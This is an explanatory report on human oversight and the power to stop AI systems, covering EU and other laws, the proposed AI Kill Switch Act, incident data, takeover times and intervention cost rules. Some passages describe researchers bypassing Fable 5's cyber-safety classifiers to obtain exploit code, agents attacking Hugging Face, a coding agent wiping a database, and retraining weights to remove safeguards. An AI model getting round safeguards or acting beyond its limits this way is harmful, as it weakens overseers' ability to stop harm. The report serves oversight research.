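The firm may still lack knowledge about the model. Developers often publish weights without the training data, so the firm may see a fault clearly but be unable to trace it to its source the way OpenAI did with the goblins. The firm also has to watch for faults that a provider would otherwise look for. If the developer finds a serious flaw and publishes corrected weights, the firm keeps running the flawed version until someone there hears about the new one and installs it. A small firm with all this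 access may therefore intervene less effectively than a customer whose provider has a large safety team.

The developer that published those weights, by contrast, probably knows more about the model than anyone else and may learn exactly what is wrong. It can remove the file from its website, publish a corrected version, warn the people it can reach, and halt any copy it runs itself. But it can't stop the copies others have downloaded, and it can't override or edit their outputs because it doesn't see them. Whoever holds a copy can pass it on, retrain it to remove safety measures, or ignore the corrected version.

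A developer could distribute its model with software that checks for permission before each use, so that the developer could later refuse permission. This would work only with cooperative users, because anyone who has the weights can run them with different software without the check.

The downloaded copies still meet ISO/IEC's two conditions for controllability as long as the people running them can see their state and give them instructions. Those people control their own copies, but the developer doesn't, so there is no single answer to whether "the model" is under control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes control at different levels and raises the possibility that a developer loses one kind of control but keeps another. The developer can't recall the old weights, but it still decides what to train and publish next.

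This developer's most effective options were available only before publication. While it held the only copy, it could have retrained the model, kept it on its own servers or cancelled the release. Once others have the weights, the developer can no longer stop the model with a single decision. It needs the cooperation of everyone who holds a copy, and it may not know who they are.

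## Who has the authority to intervene

A regulator usually has no access to an AI system's servers, and the company that has access may have no duty to switch anything off. A law can address this by requiring companies to build systems that people can stop, by requiring companies to stop a system in certain circumstances, or by letting a public authority order a company to stop one. Few laws do any of this so far.

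### The chain of powers in the EU AI Act

The strictest rules of the EU AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 14(4), as summarised in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, guard against automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and halt the system. The Act also mentions reversing an output and intervening in the system's operation.

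Suppose a company uses an AI tool to rank job applicants. A recruiter can disregard the ranking by reading the applications without it, or override it by shortlisting a low-ranked applicant. Reversing an output could mean reinstating an applicant the tool has rejected, which is an undo if the rejection letter has gone out. Article 14(4) doesn't mention editing, but "intervene" is broad enough to include it.

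Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. The provider has to supply the tool in a form that lets the recruiter do these things, but the article doesn't tell the recruiter when to do them. Other articles oblige or allow organisations to act:

| Who acts | When | What they must or may do | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | It has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk | Must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority | 26(5) |
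| Provider | It has reason to think that the system breaches the Act | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | 20 |
| National market surveillance authority | It finds that a system presents a risk and breaches the Act | Must require correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most, and take measures itself if the company does not | 79 |
| European Commission | It considers this necessary for a general-purpose model | May request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 |

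If the company's staff notice that the tool marks down everyone who has taken parental leave, the company must stop using it and tell the provider. The provider must then fix the tool or take it off the market, and the authority can intervene if the provider does nothing. Under Article 82, the authority must also act against a high-risk system that complies with every rule but still endangers people's health, safety or rights.

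Perez finds several weak points in this chain. The deployer judges for itself whether it has reason to suspect a risk, and it depends on the provider's instructions. No authority can press the stop button that Article 14 requires. The Act sets out who must inform whom but requires nobody to confirm that the system has stopped. The deadline for reporting a serious incident can be as long as 15 days, or 10 if somebody has died.

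The provider's duties can also pass to a company with less control over the system. If a recruitment agency puts its own name on the ranking tool or substantially modifies it, the agency becomes the provider. The original developer may still run the model, but has to give the agency only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. Perez notes that the Act requires this help for proving that the tool meets the rules, not for stopping the tool.

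### When the duties begin, and which agents they miss

The duties in Articles 14, 20 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit assessment, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, which would normally include a hospital's CT tool, Bauer gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also describes the postponement to 2027 and 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have applied since August 2026. A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

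Many agents will fall outside these duties even after 2027. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The category depends on what the agent is for. An agent that pays a company's invoices would probably not be high-risk, even though it could empty a bank account by mistake, so Article 14 would not require a stop button for it. The same agent would be high-risk if it assessed people's creditworthiness.

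### The right of the person affected

The AI Act gives most of its powers to those who supply, use or supervise a system. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the people a system makes decisions about have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

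*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI Act and the GDPR among the laws that apply to an agent that screens job applications. Article 14 of the AI Act would let the recruiter halt the agent, or override it before or after a rejection, whether or not anyone complained. Article 22 of the GDPR would let a rejected applicant ask for a person to reconsider the case. That may lead to an override, but only of that decision, and the agent keeps running for everyone else.

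The GDPR right also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company might try to avoid it by having a recruiter approve every rejection without reading anything. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made a related workaround harder by ruling that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Bauer reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, adding a person who cannot overturn a system's output similarly does not remove the system from the high-risk category.

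Under the AI Act, people affected by a decision can obtain an explanation of the system's role in it and complain to an authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. From January 2027, people in Colorado who receive an adverse decision will be able to request human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Perez thinks it is right that someone contesting a loan decision or a grade gets a new decision rather than the power to halt the system, because a halt makes sense when errors are systematic. The company can see a pattern across thousands of applications, but one rejected applicant can't. Perez finds that nearly all the laws he examined rely on the regulated company for the knowledge that would justify a stop.

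### Forty laws, standards and policies

Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and found that only seven contain a binding stop requirement. He defines this as a rule that lets an authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires that a system be built so that it can halt. The seven are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese regulations, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

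Only the EU Act, the older of the two Korean laws and the Vietnamese law target a system in operation. The rest apply to a service or its use. California's law, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of finding out that the licensee has changed a system so that it can no longer label content as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for other licensees.

The figure of seven in forty depends somewhat on how one counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem, and counting them as one entry would make it seven in 28. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, although California used its vehicle rules to suspend Cruise's driverless taxis. His survey therefore shows that AI-specific law contains little about stopping AI systems, but an authority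 may still have other powers.

Korea's government has the most direct power. Under a 2020 provision, the head of any central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" of an AI service to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so a company that receives a valid request may have no way to carry it out. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no dedicated body to support it, would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation. Its only provision on emergency shutdown is for funding research on how to implement it.

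Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly than any other national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. The authority can also require a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail to act. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, it can act earlier, as soon as it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm. This earlier power lasts only for a transitional period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

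No American law written for AI lets an authority halt a running system. Laws in California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law specifies what the office that receives the report should do. The state chatbot laws require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires them to end the conversation.

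The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include commitments to delay or withhold a model under certain conditions, but Perez found nothing in them about halting a model that is already running.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US House of Representatives would create such a power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office says developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use those means, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Washington Examiner's *House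 AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports penalties of up to $20 million per violation.

Perez considers the bill more practical than earlier American proposals. It distinguishes between stopping a model from producing output, cutting off access, suspending a particular pattern of use and shutting the technology down, so an order need not affect everyone. It also requires developers to preserve the model's weights and operating data when they receive an order. But it doesn't cover the servers and chips a model runs on or the power supply, and it doesn't specify the sequence in which to apply the measures.

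On 6 August Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), also from Lieu's office. The bill went to a subcommittee and had not become law by early October. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### What stops harmful systems in practice

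Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out what happens when AI systems cause harm. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents using the same written rules. He resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed in advance, and decided some cases himself. He removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

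In 972 of them, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. An apology, a lawsuit or a later software fix did not count as a stop, and neither did withdrawing a system after the harm was complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot knocked over a small child in a California shopping mall and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but under Perez's rules this does not count as a stop.

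Something did stop the system in the other 241 incidents:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical mechanism built into the system | 32 |

A built-in mechanism, which most people probably imagine when they hear "kill switch", was thus the least common of the five. In one of the private decisions, Microsoft withdrew the chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts.

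Perez also asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that nothing stopped. In 340 incidents, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Sometimes this was the technology. More often the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make somebody else use it. The balance depended heavily on the type of harm:

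| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

A court's use of a biased risk score is a typical case of missing authority. Anyone could have stopped consulting the score, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and withdrawing it. The 2016 crash in which a Tesla drove under a lorry is a typical case of missing technology, because the car's cameras did not distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky. Missing technology was the problem in 30 of the study's 35 cases involving agentic systems, which are mainly vehicles and robots. A law that gives an authority the power to order a stop would do little in those cases unless it also made companies build the means to stop the system.

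### How far to trust the incident study

The database contains only reported incidents, and public harms such as deepfakes are more likely to reach it than less visible failures. A system that somebody stops in time may cause nothing worth reporting, so the true share of harmful systems that people stop could be well above 20 percent.

The two language models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60 percent. Even careless coders would often agree, because most incidents involved no stop. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. The models could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they agreed, deliberately choosing difficult ones, and changed the answer in five.

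The finding about missing authority is the least robust. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a case of missing authority, because the main problem for victims was that nobody had a legal duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in their reasoning in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 249 were counted as missing technology instead, on the ground that nothing reliably screens out such content, technology would be the more common gap, by 375 cases to 257. Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on this classification. The result for physical harm hardly depends on it, and the small number of stops by built-in mechanisms does not depend on it at all.

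### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government caused two AI models to be withdrawn without any law designed for the purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help a cyberattack. It had released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

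Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and on Friday 12 June tried to get Anthropic to take the model down.

The two sides describe that day differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m., allowed 90 minutes to take down both models, and gave no details of the threat, while an official says the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official, who told Politico that the government used export controls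 only as "a last resort", after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official complains that the company did not take the request seriously enough, while a source close to Anthropic says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by cutting everyone off. By about ten that evening, users had lost access to Fable 5.

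Both sides accepted that the safeguards had a gap, but they disagreed about whether it mattered. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official who said that another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards had alarmed the administration, but it quotes no technical evidence from the government. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that the letter contained no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that applying this standard industry-wide would essentially halt all new releases of the most advanced models. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had much to gain from the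 result, but the government has not published evidence to the contrary.

The models came back in stages. Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also reported. The stop ended with a process change, but the new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during routine programming.

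Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented because the order targeted the mere use of a model. It also reports doubts about whether the government has this power. Perez notes that the order remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

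Acting first has some merit, because a lengthy hearing would have given attackers time to use the bypass if it had been as dangerous as officials feared. But a law can allow a fast stop and still require the government to give reasons soon afterwards. Perez proposes emergency orders that include reasons, specify the conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows they are still necessary. The June order had an immediate effect, but Anthropic and the government had to work out how to restore access to Fable 5 during the 19 days it was unavailable.

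### Blame without power

A law that assigns someone to oversee an AI system also gives people someone to blame when the system fails. Critics call a person a "liability sponge" if they are blamed for a system's failures without having had a real chance to prevent them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the same thing a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

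In the best-known case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The case is only a partial fit because the driver did have the power to intervene. The car had a working brake, and the driver had been looking at a phone. But federal investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little about driver inattention, which the company should have expected because attention tends to lapse when people watch a machine that seldom fails.

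The usual reply to the critics is that organisations can solve the problem by assigning powers clearly. On this view, it is fair to hold overseers responsible if they are allowed to stop the system, know that they are, and have a control that works. Article 26 of the AI Act partly does this by requiring deployers to choose competent, trained overseers with sufficient authority. The Act also places its duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual overseer.

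Assigning authority clearly helps when nobody knows who may intervene, but it helps much less when the overseer lacks knowledge or time. The Polish job-centre advisers and Australia's Robodebt staff had clear powers, but workloads and targets discouraged both groups from using them. Clearer written rules about their authority would have made them easier to blame without making them better able to intervene.

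AI agents make it harder to assign authority to intervene. One company may supply the model, another the agent and a third the tools, while a fourth deploys the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve it. The deployer's overseer may have full authority within that company but still be unable to stop something that runs on another company's servers.

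It is also hard to check from outside whether an overseer's power is real. Bauer observes that a regulator can see that a company has appointed and trained somebody, but not whether that person would catch an error. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The clinicians presumably all had the competence and authority that Article 26 requires.

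Bauer proposes instead to make companies that sell human oversight promise their clients a payment if the oversight fails. A company whose overseers only click "approve" could not afford to make many such promises. The payment has to exceed the loss because the client can't always prove the failure. If a missed error costs the client €10,000 and the client can prove only half of such failures, the promised payment must be €20,000 to cover the loss on average. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce a promised payment above the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has made an exception to preserve human oversight. The proposal rests on a theoretical model with assumed values, and Bauer runs a compliance consultancy. But it would put the cost of failed oversight on the organisation that decides how much time and information its overseers get.

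EU law is moving in that direction for people injured by faulty products. The Commission withdrew a planned directive on AI liability in February 2025, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that cover software. Under these rules, a court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult. An injured patient would have a better chance of recovering damages from the manufacturer of a faulty diagnostic tool, and less reason to sue only the doctor who failed to override it.

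## How the task and the cost of intervening decide the choice

Even an overseer with full authority and a working control may be too slow to prevent a harm, or may do more damage by intervening than the error would have done. The task largely determines how likely each outcome is.

### The time condition

An intervention prevents a harm only if it takes effect first. The overseer has to notice the problem, decide what to do and act, and then the system has to respond. Counting from the first sign that the overseer could notice, the condition is:

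time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond < time until the harm

An emergency stop button lets people act quickly, and decide quickly if there is a clear rule for when to press it, but it doesn't help them notice the problem. When a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, just noticing could have taken longer.

Some harm builds up gradually, so a late intervention can still prevent the rest of it. Stopping an agent halfway through deleting a set of files saves the other half. But a collision happens all at once, so braking a second too late may achieve very little.

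### A driver taking back control

Some cars drive themselves under certain conditions and signal the driver to take over when they reach their limits. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how long this takes. They measure takeover time from the car's signal to the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel or pressing the brake.

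One cited analysis of 520 cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 108 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.72 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they have been absorbed in a demanding task. A minority of drivers take much longer than the rest, so a car that allows just enough time for the average driver leaves them in danger.

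Drivers who take over from an automated car still need time to regain control after their first input. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports that drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press a button in response, and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to regain control after pressing the button.

Some cars issue takeover requests far too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports tests of two real cars in situations that made them leave their lane. The request came about half a second before the car crossed the line, so a driver who relied on it had almost no chance of responding in time. A driver who was watching the road might have noticed the drift earlier.

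Measured takeover times also leave out much of the time drivers need to notice a problem, because the car has already detected it when it makes the request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that in cars the driver must supervise constantly, drivers often take over without any request. These drivers have to detect the problem themselves, and there is no request from which to time their response.

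According to Liang and colleagues, giving drivers more time improves takeovers up to a point, but drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in that situation and add a buffer, so somebody watching a film would get an earlier request than somebody watching the road. The idea is sensible, but it depends on a good prediction, and the review identifies 23 factors that influence takeover time.

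### Insulin delivery, air traffic control and hiring

Gaube and colleagues tested their framework on several tasks with very different time limits. One is automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm predicts future levels, and a pump adjusts the background supply of insulin. The user still has to start the larger doses for meals. They can accept a recommended dose, replace it with their own, temporarily change the glucose target, check the sensor with a finger-prick test, or switch off the automation.

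A person who is awake usually has some minutes to intervene in an automated insulin pump. Suspending the pump prevents further doses, but insulin already delivered keeps working for hours, so a person who has received too much also needs sugar. Problems are harder to notice at night, because the system adjusts the background supply while the user sleeps. Its alarms get louder, but people learn to ignore alarms that sound often. Switching the automation off is also risky if nobody is awake to manage the insulin by hand.

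In air traffic control, AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warn of possible collisions and recommend new routes. A controller can accept a recommendation, modify it, override it, or check with a pilot or supervisor first. Aircraft "cannot be parked or paused", so controllers must solve problems while the planes are in the air. They can disable a faulty tool and work by hand. Many organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely.

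Supervisors can also give controllers more time before anything goes wrong. If one controller has too many aircraft, a supervisor can split the sector so that each controller has fewer predictions to check. Changing the software takes much longer, because new versions often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them.

In the hiring example, a system scores recorded job interviews. One part transcribes the applicant's answers, and another rates the applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager who suspects this can ignore the score and assess the recording. Technicians and compliance officers can stop the scoring altogether.

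The manager can usually wait a day before deciding whom to invite, so nobody has to act within seconds. The number of applicants is the bigger problem, because assessing 500 recordings at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours. A tool that flags poor sound or transcription errors helps the manager choose which recordings to check.

The time available to intervene also depends on how much of the task the company automates. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that rank applicants, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. If the company also lets the agent send the emails, the time to correct a bad score shrinks from days to seconds.

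### How the type of task limits the options

A system that controls something continuously replaces each output almost immediately. Rejecting one steering command from a car achieves nothing if the next one repeats the mistake, so the driver has to take over the steering for a while. Decisions about separate cases are easier to override because they can usually wait. An interview score can wait until somebody checks it, and the delay may be annoying but rarely endangers anyone.

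An overseer has to catch irreversible actions before they happen, but these may be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. Claude, Anthropic's model, classified only 0.8 percent of them as irreversible. An overseer who had to approve only those actions would see about 8 requests per 1,000 actions on average, though an agent that emails customers all day would produce many more. Claude looked at actions one at a time, so it could miss harm that arises from a series of reversible steps.

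When a system produces many outputs, it is hard to check each one but easier to see patterns across them. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which physicians seemed to have difficulty detecting malfunctions, and requiring them to make an independent assessment didn't help. The study suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect faults across many cases. They can then stop or change the system, while physicians can only override the errors they notice.

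### What an intervention costs

Suppose a company suspends its hiring tool because it seems to treat some applicants unfairly. Technicians spend days investigating. Managers have to assess every recording themselves, so applicants wait longer and some accept other jobs. Before restarting the tool, the company has to test it and work through the backlog. The company's reputation may suffer if applicants hear that it doubted its own tool. If the suspicion was wrong and the managers are less fair than the tool, the suspension harms applicants.

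The main drawbacks of intervening are effort, delay, lost service, restarting, damage to reputation, and harm from intervening wrongly, and their size varies greatly. Ignoring one applicant's score takes a manager ten minutes, with the risk that the manager's own judgement is worse. Even small drawbacks add up when someone faces them hundreds of times a day.

### When intervening is worth the cost

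A simple rule weighs the cost of an intervention against the harm it can be expected to prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the system's output will cause harm, *L* the loss if it does, *r* the share of that loss the intervention prevents, and *C* the cost of intervening. The expected loss is *p* × *L* without the intervention and *C* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* with it. Intervening is therefore worthwhile if

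*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to decide claims, and each wrong decision costs €10,000. A clerk can override a decision with €50 worth of time, and overriding a wrong one prevents 90 percent of the loss on average. If *p* is the probability that a decision is wrong, the override is worthwhile when *p* × 0.9 × €10,000 is more than €50, which means *p* is above about 0.56 percent.

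The insurer could also stop the system for a week. This would cost €200,000, mainly because customers would have to wait, but it would keep the faulty system from deciding 500 more claims. The expected benefit is 500 × *p* × 0.9 × €10,000, where *p* is the system's error rate across all the claims, so the stop is worthwhile only if *p* is above 4.4 percent. For the override, *p* is instead the chance that one particular decision is wrong, given what the clerk knows about it.

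The insurer should compare interventions with each other as well as with doing nothing, because one that passes this test may still be worse than another. At an error rate of 5 percent, the stop brings a net gain of €25,000, but overriding 100 of the 500 decisions brings €40,000, if clerks have time to do it. At 10 percent, the stop brings €250,000 and the 100 overrides bring only €85,000.

The rule accounts for the time condition through *r*. If the insurer pays a claim before the clerk can act and can't recover the money, *r* is zero and the override isn't worth even €50.

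Harm from a wrong intervention can change the result considerably. Suppose overriding a correct decision costs the insurer another €500 in complaints and appeals. Calling this *W*, the condition becomes

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *W*.

The override is then worthwhile only when *p* is above 5.8 percent, about ten times the earlier threshold. Spoiling correct outputs is also why the overseer of 1,000 outputs did net harm despite catching most of the errors.

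### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

A clerk can't observe *p* directly and has to infer it from signs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this with signal detection theory, which separates two influences on whether a person reports an error: sensitivity, which is how well they can distinguish wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, which is how readily they report an error for a given amount of evidence.

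Suppose the system gets 1 percent of claims wrong, and the dates on the claim don't match in 60 percent of its wrong decisions and 3 percent of its right ones. Out of 10,000 decisions, 100 are wrong, and 60 of those have mismatched dates, as do 297 of the 9,900 right decisions. A decision with mismatched dates therefore has a 17 percent chance of being wrong (60 out of 357), compared with 0.4 percent when the dates match. With a threshold of 5.8 percent, the clerk should override only the decisions with mismatched dates.

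Now suppose mismatched dates also appear in 30 percent of the right decisions. A mismatch then means only a 2 percent chance of error, so the clerk should not override a decision because of one. Telling the clerk to be stricter would produce more overrides without making them more accurate. The clerk needs better evidence, such as the original documents.

In these terms, the cost rule determines an overseer's ideal response bias, or how much evidence they should require before intervening. In laboratory tasks, people adjust this bias when signals become more or less common, but usually by too little.

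Langer and colleagues apply the same analysis to unfair outputs, which people can identify only if they have a standard of fairness. Two hiring managers with the same evidence may use different standards and so disagree about whether a score is unfair. Better detection won't settle that disagreement.

### What the rule leaves out

Overseers seldom know *p*, *r* or *L* well, and a new system has no record to estimate them from. Calculating the threshold may still help, because an overseer who can't say whether the chance of error is 2 or 10 percent can act with some confidence if the threshold is 0.56 percent.

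The rule also adds up gains and losses without considering who bears them. The clerk bears the effort and perhaps the blame for an override, while the insurer or the customer benefits, so the rule can recommend an override that the clerk has good personal reasons to avoid. It also treats a small chance of an enormous loss the same as a large chance of a modest one when the expected losses are equal, although many people would give up more to avoid a catastrophe. And some losses, such as a violation of an applicant's right to fair treatment, may not belong in a calculation where the company's convenience can outweigh them.

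Finally, stopping a system can be worthwhile because it gives people time to find out what is wrong. A calculation that covers only the next 500 claims leaves out this benefit.

### Why pilots rarely go around

Pilots seldom break off an unstable landing approach, although the rule for doing so is clear and they have good training and full authority. Airline policies require a go-around, which means breaking off the landing and trying again, if an approach is unstable, for instance because the plane is too fast or too high. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) puts unstable approaches at about 4 percent of the total. Pilots break off only about 3 percent of those, so roughly one approach in 1,000 ends in a go-around for this reason.

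Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, cite a study of 16 years of runway excursions, accidents in which a plane leaves the runway. It found that deciding to go around could have prevented 83 percent of them. This figure covers only flights that ended in accidents, so it doesn't show how dangerous a typical unstable approach is.

Go-arounds have risks too. Pilots reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits, in one in ten go-arounds. Loss of control is also more likely during a go-around than in other phases of flight. Blajev and Curtis conclude that pilots should go around only when landing would be riskier, which applies the cost rule to aviation.

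Some of the pilots who landed may therefore have been right. Pilots told the researchers that the official criteria were unrealistic, and the project found that the Foundation's own guidance might encourage go-arounds when the risk was very low. But it also found that pilots had little awareness of the risks of landing and that managers largely ignored violations. If nearly all pilots land from unstable approaches, and nearly always do so without an accident, they come to believe that the rule doesn't matter.

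The report recommends criteria that make more sense to pilots, and follow-up without punishment after every landing from an unstable approach. It suggests that automatic alerts could be the most effective measure. An alert would leave less to the pilot's judgement when it is hard to stop and think, though it wouldn't make the go-around itself any safer.

### How users of coding agents intervene

Users of Claude Code change how they intervene as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 percent. Interruptions also increased, from 5 percent of turns for people with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent for more experienced users. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.)

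Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation fits the figures, but the figures don't measure whether the interruptions came in time. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. The agent finished about 91 percent of experienced users' turns without interruption.

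Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so users often have little time to interrupt. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, and few people will watch an agent closely for that long.

People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information or correct it, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Most interruptions probably had little to do with danger. The agent also stopped by itself with questions for the user, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Users then don't have to notice that the agent needs help, but this works only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

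### Approval fatigue

Asking people to approve every action gives them less control than it seems to, because they stop paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39 percent of its plans. Nearly every individual command is harmless, so users have less reason to read one than to read a plan. They may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

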